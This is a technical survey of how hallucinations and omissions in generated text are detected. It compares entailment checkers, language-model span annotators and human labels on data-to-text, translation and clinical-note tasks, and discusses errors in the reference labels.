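| WebNLG | Clumsy template | 22 |
| WebNLG | Crowd rating wrong for no clear reason | 22 |
| WebNLG | Raters marked down clumsy or ungrammatical writing | 14 |
| WebNLG | Value written in a different format | 7 |
| Restaurants | Interpretation of a value | 40 |
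| Restaurants | Missing or overly broad pattern in the script | 33 |
| Restaurants | Borderline wording | 18 |
| Restaurants | Added content unrelated to any slot | 8 |

One clumsy template turned René Goscinny's nationality into "René Goscinny was French people". Another produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", wording that suits a country better than a novel, and the detector then flagged "aenir is written in english" as a hallucination. In one format error, the detector reported an omission because a comic hero's name is "Asterix (comicsCharacter)" in the graph but "Asterix" in the text.

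In the restaurant descriptions, the detector rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20 and "adult only" for a place that is not family-friendly. People who work with E2E generally accept the second wording, but the rejection is defensible. A restaurant can be unsuitable for families without barring children, so the text is stronger than the input. A better entailment model would not settle such a case, because the answer depends on how strictly one reads the text.

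The crowdworkers marked down a correct but disorganised text about ajoblanco, a Spanish dish, to an average of 2.33, so it counted as an error. The detector, by contrast, tends to pass badly written texts and can miss real mistakes as a result. In an example from the 2022 repetition, the graph gives Levan Khomeriki as the manager of the football club Dinamo Batumi and Aleksandre Guruli as a player there. The detector passed the text "fc dinamo batumi was at levan khomeriki and manages aleksandre guruli".

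### Errors in the reference labels

Dušek and Kasner conclude that their detector is probably more accurate than the scores suggest. If it was right in 42% of all its WebNLG disagreements with the crowd, its accuracy would rise from 0.775 to about 0.87. This assumes that every label they agreed on was correct, but nobody checked those labels. If more than about 12% of them were wrong, the true accuracy would be below 0.775. For the restaurant data, the threshold is only about 4%.

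Wrong reference labels can distort a detector's score in either direction. Suppose a detector and a set of yes-or-no reference labels are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the detector scores below its true accuracy. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every text and the detector scores 100%. Shared mistakes are likely with the slot error script, which has no patterns for off-topic praise. If a text calls a restaurant "beautiful" without support from the input and the entailment model misses the error, both tools label the text correct and the test counts this as a success.

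*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found both effects in four older datasets whose labels mark whether a text is consistent with a source. Several language models relabeled 160 texts from each dataset, and two of the researchers then rechecked every text where the models disagreed with the original label. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. The table shows the effect on three detectors' scores. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

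| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| Entailment model, fine-tuned on these datasets | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on these datasets | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

GPT-4 had lost points for correct answers. DeBERTa's training data contained the same kinds of labelling error as the test data, so DeBERTa probably gained points for repeating those errors. The entailment model, a version of DeBERTa first trained on entailment with other datasets, lost less.

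The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Because Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the disagreements, a label could change only to the one the language models had chosen. The correction could raise but not lower the combined score of these models, which included GPT-4. Dušek and Kasner's check has the same bias in favour of their detector. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreed labels would remove this bias.

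### Later checkers

The 2020 figures come from a small model used without adaptation. Later researchers kept the idea of testing facts one at a time but changed much of the rest of the method.

The third step cannot locate a hallucination. One way to address this is to check each claim separately, as Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) do in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. They use a language model to split the generated text into short claims, then test each claim against passages of the source with an entailment model. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability in any passage minus its highest contradiction probability. A clearly negative score means that the source contradicts the claim, and a score near zero means that the source does not support it. On news summaries, testing the whole text at once found 52% of the faulty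 summaries with a precision of 0.83. The claim-level method found at least 96%, but precision fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that their method splits both the text and the source, so it is unclear which change helped.

Whether such a score separates distortions from additions depends on the entailment model. With the probabilities from the Blue Spice example, the sentence about kids would score 0.11 − 0.72 = −0.61 and count as contradicted, although it is an addition.

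This method also tests only one direction, so it cannot find omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) shows that a one-way score can be misleading. Language models explained Formula 1 strategy decisions using timing data, from which a program could list all the relevant facts. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported claims among six models, 0.89, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last when both measures were counted. The same model covered 84% of the facts in English, so it does not give short, safe answers in every language.

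*XQDT* keeps both directions but replaces the entailment model with a language model fine-tuned on artificial errors. This model labels each input triple as correct, omitted or incorrect and lists any extra facts in the text, so distortions now have their own label. The study also retested the 2020 detector alongside several sizes of the new one. The table compares the 2020 detector with the new version based on Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

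| Test | 2020 detector | XQDT, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, correlation with annotated precision and recall combined | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| WebNLG 2020, correlation with slider ratings of single texts | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Restaurants, F-measure for missing content | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Restaurants, F-measure for added content | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The newer model is clearly better on only one of the four. The handwritten templates still work well for restaurants, and the human labels may be too noisy to show an improvement elsewhere. Annotators agreed barely more than chance on added content in the restaurant texts, so the two low scores there mean little. The new model also did better on artificial errors than on real ones. Its average F-measure was 0.91 on altered WebNLG pairs and 0.69 on naturally faulty KELM texts, although the two figures were calculated differently.

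Some newer checkers write out their reasoning before they decide. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to do this. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on a standard collection of claims and documents, compared with 57.5% for the same model trained to answer directly and 77.4% for MiniCheck, a specialised checker seven times its size. ThinknCheck's only verdicts are supported and not supported, so it does not distinguish contradictions from additions. Label errors may matter here too. Rao and colleagues discarded the 21% of their training examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, which would remove both wrong labels and difficult examples that the human had labelled correctly.

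In *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), large language models perform every step of the check. They split a claim, look for evidence for each part and then decide whether the claim is supported. Compared with a plain prompt, this method raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 percentage points over three datasets.

Small entailment models remain useful because they take little compute to run. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that accepts an entailment model's verdict only when its confidence is above 0.99 and passes every other claim to a large language model. On claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the entailment model was right 98.5% of the time above that threshold but only about 68% of the time between 0.90 and 0.95. The entailment model settled about 40% of the claims. The correct verdict that Blue Spice is by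 the riverside had a confidence of 0.97, so under this rule that claim would have gone to the larger model.

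## Language models as error annotators

A large language model can read the data in their original format, together with written guidelines like those for human annotators, and list the errors it finds in a text. Researchers can search for other kinds of error by changing only the guidelines. An entailment model, by contrast, needs the data in sentence form and outputs one of three labels. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six large language models with human annotators on three tasks, and its prompt is a good example of the method.

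### From guidelines to marked words

The prompt for data-to-text generation defines six categories of error: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. Most distortions would count as contradictory and most additions as not checkable. The guidelines also cover borderline cases. For example, the model should accept rounded temperatures, ignore subjective descriptions, skip anything it is unsure about and mark a whole fact instead of a single word.

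The model writes its answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. For each error it gives a reason, the exact faulty words and a category number. A program then searches the text for the quoted words to find their position. For the faulty text about Blaha, a good answer would have two entries:

| Reason | Quoted words | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The surname in the data is Blaha | "John E Blaya" | Contradictory |
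| The data do not mention NASA | "later joined NASA" | Not checkable |

The list of annotated errors has no entry for the missing birthplace. Kasner and colleagues recommend combining span annotation with another method to handle omissions. However, their prompt for annotating translations includes omission among the usual errors and doesn't explain which words the model should mark.

Detailed guidelines make a large difference. On 84 texts, removing them lowered the F-measure from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Five worked examples helped Llama 3.3 (0.25) but not DeepSeek-R1 (0.21). When instructed to reason step by step before answering, Llama 3.3 marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, and its F-measure fell to 0.09, because it tended to drop an error whenever its reasoning produced an argument against marking it.

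When language models quote a text, they tend to "fix" typos, capital letters and even false statements, as Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*. This is a particular problem in error detection, because the model may correct the error it should quote. If it detects the misspelt surname but quotes it as "John E Blaha", the search finds nothing and a correct detection is lost. Approximate matching would recover it, but could attach other quotes to the wrong words.

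A quote is also ambiguous if the same words occur twice and only one occurrence is wrong. The model can add a number to identify the occurrence. In an artificial search task with many repeated words, this raised Llama 3.3's F-measure from 48.5% to 86.5%. It did not clearly help with translation errors, where the faulty words are mostly unique.

Semin and colleagues also tested other ways of marking words. Having the model copy the whole text with tags around the errors gave the most consistent results, but it usually requires the longest answers. Asking for character positions worked badly because language models are poor at counting characters. The team's own method, LogitMatch, restricts the model while it writes a quote, so that it can only produce a continuous passage of the text. This ensures that the quote can be found in the text, although the model can still choose the wrong passage.

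Software can also force the model to produce valid JSON. This prevents most unreadable answers but sometimes makes the annotations worse, because it stops some models from writing out their reasoning before they answer. Kasner and colleagues had the model write the reason for each error before quoting it. Even so, GPT-4o occasionally wrote that a passage agreed with the data and still marked it as an error.

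Using tags, Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, had an F-measure of 89% when marking names of people, places and organisations, but only 14% when marking translation errors. Since it evidently could mark words in a text, the output format is probably not the main difficulty. It either failed to detect the translation errors or counted different things as errors than the human annotators did.

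### Six models compared with human annotators

The study by Kasner and colleagues covers tasks with very different numbers of categories:

| Task | Texts | Categories | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports generated from data | 1,296 | 6 | Crowdworkers |
| Translations from English into nine languages | 2,854 | 2 | Professional translators |
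| Propaganda techniques in news articles | 100 | 18 | Experts |

The researchers collected the data-to-text labels themselves, so no model could have seen them in training. Of the 230 crowdworkers who took a qualification test, 50 passed by reaching an F-measure above 0.5 against the researchers' own annotations, and 45 of those then annotated the texts. The six models were current in early 2025. Together, the models and crowdworkers produced more than 40,000 span annotations.

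The F-measure in this study gives partial credit for overlapping characters. It also requires the same category, except in the second column of results. The last column gives the share of data-to-text outputs in which the annotator marked at least one error.

| Annotator | Data-to-text | Data-to-text, any category | Translation | Propaganda | Data-to-text outputs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
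| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 56% |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 71% |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | – | – | 71% |

On the data-to-text outputs, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The models often marked the same words as the crowdworkers did but chose a different category, so agreement scores are much higher when categories are ignored.

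Gemini and the crowdworkers both found errors in 71% of the outputs, yet Gemini's F-measure was only 0.28. A detector can therefore match the human error rate while marking mostly different errors. The rates differed on the translations, where professional translators marked an error in 34% of the texts, Gemini in 50% and Llama 3.3 in 94%.

### Equal accuracy with moderate agreement

Kasner and colleagues then checked 216 model annotations by hand, half from the data-to-text task and half from the propaganda task, without knowing which model had produced them. They judged 49.5% to be correct. The correct ones overlapped surprisingly little with the human annotations, so the researchers also checked 108 annotations by crowdworkers. The table compares the model and crowdworker annotations on the data-to-text task.

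| Verdict | Models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

The difference between 52 and 49 correct annotations is well within what chance would produce, so the models appear to be about as accurate as crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. An F-measure of 0.3 or less is consistent with this, because two equally good annotators can easily disagree that much. Suppose that half of each annotator's marks are correct and that each finds half of the real errors. On average, the second annotator will also have marked half of the real errors that the first one found, so only 25% of the first annotator's marks will match, apart from false marks that coincide by chance.

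The share of real errors that each annotator finds is assumed here, because the researchers checked only the annotations and didn't look for errors that everyone had missed. But the overlap figures fit this explanation. The model annotations that the researchers judged correct had a 24% character overlap with human annotations, or 51% if categories are ignored. The crowdworkers must have missed many real errors or labelled them differently. An F-measure of 0.3 against their labels therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a model's annotations are wrong.

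The check is too small to rank the models reliably, with only 18 annotations per model and task. It also used equal numbers of annotations from each category, so rare errors had as much weight as common ones, and only one researcher judged each annotation. Better guidelines would probably prevent some of the models' mistakes, such as marking rounded values as misleading. Others were more serious, such as a false statement that the data contained no wind speed measurements.

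Annotating 1,000 data-to-text outputs cost about $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. The crowdworkers took 129 seconds per output on average, compared with 22 for o3-mini and 9 for Claude. These prices don't include checking the model against expert annotations on a sample of the data, which Kasner and colleagues recommend whenever the categories or guidelines are new.

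### Missing details and true additions

Some errors are hard to mark as spans. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a summary that gives the age of both Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as 39, although Armstrong was 38. An annotator could mark the number, the word "both" or Armstrong's name. Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoid this choice by describing each error in a sentence. Their benchmark, FINAL, contains 1,405 summaries with such descriptions.

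One dataset of summary errors began with 1,650 summaries from an older dataset, DeFacto, whose annotators had explained what was wrong with each faulty summary. Splitting these explanations into separate error descriptions gave 1,627 errors. The researchers noticed that many others were missing, so they asked a language model to suggest more, including doubtful cases, and reviewed the suggestions themselves. This raised the total by 31% to 2,131 and revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled as correct. On 150 examples that two people reviewed, Cohen's kappa was 0.73. The researchers removed 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was a real error.

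If the final labels are right, the earlier ones covered only about three-quarters of the errors. A detector tested on the earlier labels would have lost precision each time it correctly found one of the missing errors. The new labels may still favour language models, since errors that neither the original annotators nor the model noticed are probably still missing, so recall on this benchmark could be somewhat too high.

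All four models in the 2025 test date from 2024. When prompted to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F-measure, 0.67, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored between 0.56 and 0.59. GPT-4o was also used to check whether a model's description matched one in the benchmark. This seems to have worked well, since its matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 against human matches.

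Asking the models first whether a summary contained any error made the results worse. When they listed errors only for the summaries they had labelled faulty, their average F-measure fell from 0.60 to 0.54. They flagged errors less readily when asked the yes-or-no question and missed many faulty summaries. To estimate the share of faulty texts, it may therefore be better to request a list of errors for each text and count the texts with at least one listed error.

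Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 100 false alarms from each model. The two most common causes were failing to infer a statement from the source and flagging a detail because the summary had left it out. In the second case, the models labelled omissions as inconsistencies, although the prompt limited the check to facts in the summary. Most of these omissions are not errors in a summary. In data-to-text generation, they might be real errors with the wrong label, which would lower the count of omissions and raise that of distortions or additions.

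The models also missed many real errors. In samples of 150 missed errors per model, the most common type was information that was true but absent from the source, like the clause about Blaha joining NASA. The researchers suspected that the models failed to flag such statements because they had learned the same facts in training. To test this, the researchers replaced the true information with similar false information, such as a different city's name. GPT-4o then detected 88.1% of the errors it had missed. The source supported neither version, so the truth of the statement must have influenced the model. The same effect could explain why the two judges in the study by Priyanka and colleagues flagged only one of the twelve unsupported elaborations.

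A test with invented additions would therefore overestimate how well a language model detects additions in practice, where many are true. A similar problem may arise with famous people and places, which are common in WebNLG.

### Ratings and reformatted triples

Language models can also rate a whole text without listing its errors. *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compares 29 automatic methods by their correlation with human ratings of whether a text expresses its triples correctly. The study used 100 texts from the 2017 WebNLG competition and 100 from a new dataset about people and cities, which none of the methods could have seen in training. Three people and three language models (Command R+, Llama 3 and Mistral) rated each text on the same three-point scale. The study also combined the three models' ratings.

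The researchers ran every method twice, once on the original triples and once on a more readable version in which they replaced special characters with spaces and removed extra spaces. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Method | WebNLG, original | WebNLG, reformatted | New data, original | New data, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three language models combined | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
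| Command R+ | 0.518 | 0.214 | 0.727 | 0.729 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| SBERT (Euclidean distance) | 0.507 | 0.582 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| ROUGE-1 (F-measure) | 0.309 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.387 |

BLEURT is a smaller model trained to predict human ratings, SBERT compares numerical representations of two texts, and ROUGE-1 counts shared words. The best correlation on WebNLG was 0.635, from the combined language models, and the best on the new data was 0.733, from BLEURT. With only 100 texts, each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so BLEURT's lead over Command R+ on the new data could be due to chance.

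The drop on the reformatted WebNLG triples is too large to dismiss in this way, and it affected all three language models. Huidrom and colleagues think the models had almost certainly seen WebNLG in training. If so, they may have recognised which graph and text belonged together, and the new format may have made this harder. The same change had little effect on the new data, which supports this explanation, but nobody tested directly whether the models had memorised WebNLG. Familiarity also can't be the only influence, since the models did better on the new data than on WebNLG. Huidrom and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the new texts were generally of higher quality.

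A language model may do well on WebNLG because of a detail of the format that is unrelated to the errors. Reformatting the same triples is an easy way to check for this before using the model as a detector.

### Error counts and rankings in 2026

More recent models have been better at ranking text-generation systems than at counting their errors. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark errors in texts from five domains. The prompt excluded omissions, which the models rated separately on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, three members of the research team annotated 240 of the texts, produced by four systems. The table shows the average number of errors per text, calculated from the counts published in August 2026.

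| Domain | Human annotators | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Chart captions | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Wikidata descriptions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Ice hockey reports | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In the weather forecasts, Gemini marked more than twice as many errors as the human annotators, while in the hockey reports GPT-5.1 marked only half as many as they did. A single correction factor would therefore not convert the models' counts into human ones. The choice of category varied even more. In the same 48 weather forecasts, Gemini marked 57 passages as misleading and GPT-5.1 marked 7. Human annotators agreed barely better than chance on this category, so neither count is necessarily wrong.

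The ranking of systems was more stable. Across the four systems, the correlation between human and GPT-5.1 error counts ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for weather and phones. With only four systems, two unrelated sets of counts would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.94, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. But the correlation was positive in all five domains, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two models' annotations also agreed far better on systems (0.96) than on single texts (0.67), based on the outputs of 14 systems.

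Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, report a clear advantage for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in finding translation errors. Professional translators marked errors in 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages. In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.2 had an F-measure of 0.55 against their annotations, compared with 0.28 for xCOMET-XXL, a model built specifically to find translation errors. Three other language models had between 0.13 and 0.23, including the company's older model GPT-4o-mini, with 0.15.

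These scores are not directly comparable with the lower ones for translation in Kasner and colleagues' study, because Thellmann and colleagues counted two spans as a match if they shared at least 80% of the shorter one. A single marked word inside a long marked passage was therefore enough. GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the human annotations, and its F-measure ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Only one translator worked on each language, so it's unclear how high a second translator would have scored.

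Some disagreements came from mistakes in the English originals. One question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation reproduced the mistake. An annotator who marks the German word has found a real error, but not one the translation introduced. Mistral-Large marked such places more often than the translators did, and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-5.2 because that model had itself identified the mistakes in the originals.

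*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) is the largest of the 2026 comparisons, with 6,461 texts from six tasks. Its results, from October 2026, show that training on similar data still helps. On data-to-text outputs from the RAGTruth dataset, a version of the much older Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same dataset had an F-measure of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. On summaries from two other datasets, the fine-tuned model scored 0.32 and 0.36, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.39 and 0.51. Without reasoning before answering, GPT-5-mini scored only 0.32 on the data-to-text outputs.

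Across all six tasks, GPT-5-mini had an average F-measure of 0.50, although it found at least part of 74.9% of the human-annotated spans. The F-measure is lower partly because the model and the humans set span boundaries differently. When the model's spans were too long, they exceeded the human ones by 23 words on average. Belikova and Rykov propose an additional score for cases in which one span lies inside another, which would make such disagreements easier to recognise.

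GPT-5-mini missed the other 2,524 human spans entirely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify these, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If that is correct, about 16% of all the human spans are wrong. However, nobody checked the classifications by hand. The two models also come from the same company and may have the same weaknesses. If both tend to accept true statements that the source does not support, GPT-5.4 would wrongly classify some of GPT-5-mini's misses as annotator mistakes.

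Even with a strong model, the result can depend on the definition in the prompt. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in 2026, on 900 answers to general knowledge questions. Human annotators had labelled an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific claim. One prompt gave the models this definition, and another told them to flag anything that the short reference answer did not support.

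With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers and missed 4 hallucinations. With the other prompt, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.02 to 0.31 with the stricter prompt and 0.62 to 0.78 with the other, depending on which model had written the answers. The kappa for Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from a range of 0.69 to 0.74 to a range of 0.71 to 0.76. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81. These scores are from October 2026.

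Under the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 was supposed to flag true details that the reference lacked, and many correct answers contained such details. Most of its false alarms under that prompt were therefore probably not failures to understand the answers. The stricter definition would be the right one for WebNLG, because the more lenient prompt would let through true additions such as the clause about NASA.

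## Omissions in translations, summaries and clinical notes

An annotator who checks a text against an RDF graph has a list of everything the text should contain, but a source document comes without one. For a translation, the annotator can use the source words as the list, because a translation has to keep everything. A list for a summary would depend on which content is important, and two people can reasonably disagree about that.

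An invented record of a consultation reads, "Ms Hall has had a cough for three weeks. She is allergic to penicillin. Her sister is visiting from Leeds. The doctor prescribed clarithromycin and asked her to return in a week if the cough persists." A summary for a pharmacist might read, "Allergic to penicillin. Prescribed clarithromycin for a cough." A summary for the next doctor might read, "Three-week cough. Started clarithromycin, review in a week if no better."

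| Content of the record | Pharmacist's summary | Doctor's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | Yes | Yes |
| Duration of three weeks | No | Yes |
| Penicillin allergy | Yes | No |
| Sister's visit | No | No |
| Clarithromycin | Yes | Yes |
| Return in a week | No | Yes |

A translation that left out the sister would be faulty, but both summaries correctly omit her. The allergy is harder to judge. Leaving it out of the doctor's summary is dangerous unless the patient's file already displays it, and an annotator who sees only the record and the summary can't know whether it does.

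### Marking omitted words in translations

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed annotation of omissions in translation. It contains sentences translated by the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model. The sentences cover 18 directions, with 144 to 197 sentences in each: English to and from Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and Spanish to and from Yoruba. Professional translators marked omitted words in the source and hallucinated words in the translation. Each sentence also has a severity label based on the number of marked words. An error is "word-level" if one or two words are marked, partial if three or more are, and full if all but one or two are.

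Under the guidelines, a wrong word counts as a hallucination rather than a mistranslation only if the annotator can find no plausible connection between it and a word in the source. This keeps distortions out of the hallucination labels, but annotators sometimes still mark the mistranslated source words as omitted. In one English sentence, a hockey player has "2 goals and 2 assists" in a win over the Atlanta Thrashers. In the Chinese translation, he receives two awards in a match in Atlanta, and then receives none. The annotators marked only the contradictory last clause as hallucinated, presumably because they took the two awards for a mistranslation of the goals and assists. But they also marked the goals and assists in the English sentence as omitted.

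Counting omitted words is also a crude way to measure severity. The annotators marked "in a way" as omitted from the Spanish translation of "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public", although a reader loses nothing without it. Some omissions don't matter even in translation, where everything has to be kept.

In every translation direction, at least 17% of the translations had an omission and at least 3% had a hallucination. These rates don't show how often errors occur naturally, because Dale and colleagues chose only about a quarter of the sentences at random and used automatic detectors to find the others, so that the data would contain enough errors. There is no figure for agreement between annotators. One translator annotated each sentence and a second reviewed the labels, after both had scored at least 96% on a qualification test.

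Most full hallucinations are also full omissions, because a translation unrelated to its source leaves out all of the source's content. A detector that only recognises hallucinations could therefore appear to find omissions. To avoid this, Dale and colleagues tested omission detection only on translations without hallucinations. The scores below are averages over the 18 translation directions and measure how often a detector ranks the worse of two translations as worse, so 0.5 is chance.

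| Detector | What it measures | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The model's confidence in its own translation | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ALTI | How much the source contributed to each translated word | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTI, reversed | How much each source word contributed to the translation | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| LaBSE | Similarity of the two sentences' vectors | 0.78 | 0.64 |
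| XNLI | Entailment in both directions | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The two versions of ALTI use the same information from inside the translation model. The version that starts from the translated words detects hallucinations but is useless for omissions, and the reverse is true of the version that starts from the source words. The model's confidence is a poor guide to omissions, probably because a fluent translation can be correct in what it includes but still lack a clause.

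Detection scores differed greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. For hallucinations and omissions together, the entailment model scored 0.79 on the languages with plenty of training data and 0.52, near chance, on Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba paired with English. Testing on artificial errors would also have led to choosing the wrong detector. When Dale and colleagues weakened the translation model's connection to the source to provoke more errors, the entailment model detected omissions better than reversed ALTI (0.69 against 0.62).

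Thellmann and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's lead over older models on all types of translation error together, so the lead may differ for omissions alone.

### Doctors' annotation of clinical notes

Summaries of medical consultations have received the most thorough expert annotation, because doctors already use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes, most of them written by GPT-4. Two doctors read each note and marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

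| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentence in the note | Sentence in the transcript |
| Sentences marked | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but there are nine times as many omissions as hallucinations per note. This is because the omission rate is calculated per transcript sentence and the hallucination rate per note sentence, and a consultation has about 110 sentences while a note has about 29. The 49,590 transcript sentences include greetings and small talk, and most of them may not belong in a note. If only one transcript sentence in five were clinically relevant, the notes would lack 17% of the relevant sentences, not 3.45%. The article does not give the number of relevant sentences,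 so we can't calculate the real figure.

The hallucination rate depends on the style of the note. Some prompts asked GPT-4 for bullet points and single words, which changes the number of "sentences" without changing the number of false statements.

Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of omissions, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checks only for false statements would miss most of the major errors.

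The rates also combine 18 experiments, most with different prompts, so the rate of 1.47% describes this set of experiments and not any one system. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from it. Its 25 notes had 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. In one of the best experiments, 25 notes had three hallucinations and no major omissions. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's and fewer omissions.

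A senior clinician settled disagreements between the two doctors, but the article does not report how often they disagreed. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts.

The label "hallucination" covers distortions here too, since in 56 of the 191 cases the note negated a clinically relevant fact. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers compared summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with the original doctors' notes for 100 emergency visits, and marked inaccuracies, hallucinations and clinical omissions separately. They found that a single error had a low potential for harm on average.

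*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. The lower figure matches the rate per sentence found by Asgari and colleagues. If each of their 191 hallucinated sentences came from a different note, 42% of the notes would contain a hallucination.

### The standard of importance

The reviewer's standard can affect the count even more than the unit does. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products wrote about 142 consultations. Language models searched the notes for possible errors, then a panel of two models, with a third to break ties, tried to refute each one. The panel confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

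The panel confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. To find out why, Fox and colleagues had a language model classify 40 of the rejected omissions:

| Reason for rejection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Not important enough | 17 |
| Stated elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| Not required in this kind of note | 9 |
| Wrongly rejected | 3 |
| Never in the transcript | 1 |

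In 26 of the 40 cases, the fact was missing and the panel had decided it wasn't needed. A suspected fabrication is easier to settle because the reviewer only has to check whether the transcript supports it.

In a separate experiment, one model reviewed the same 1,295 suspected errors of all types under two different instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and 79.0% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 28% under the first instruction and 97% under the second.

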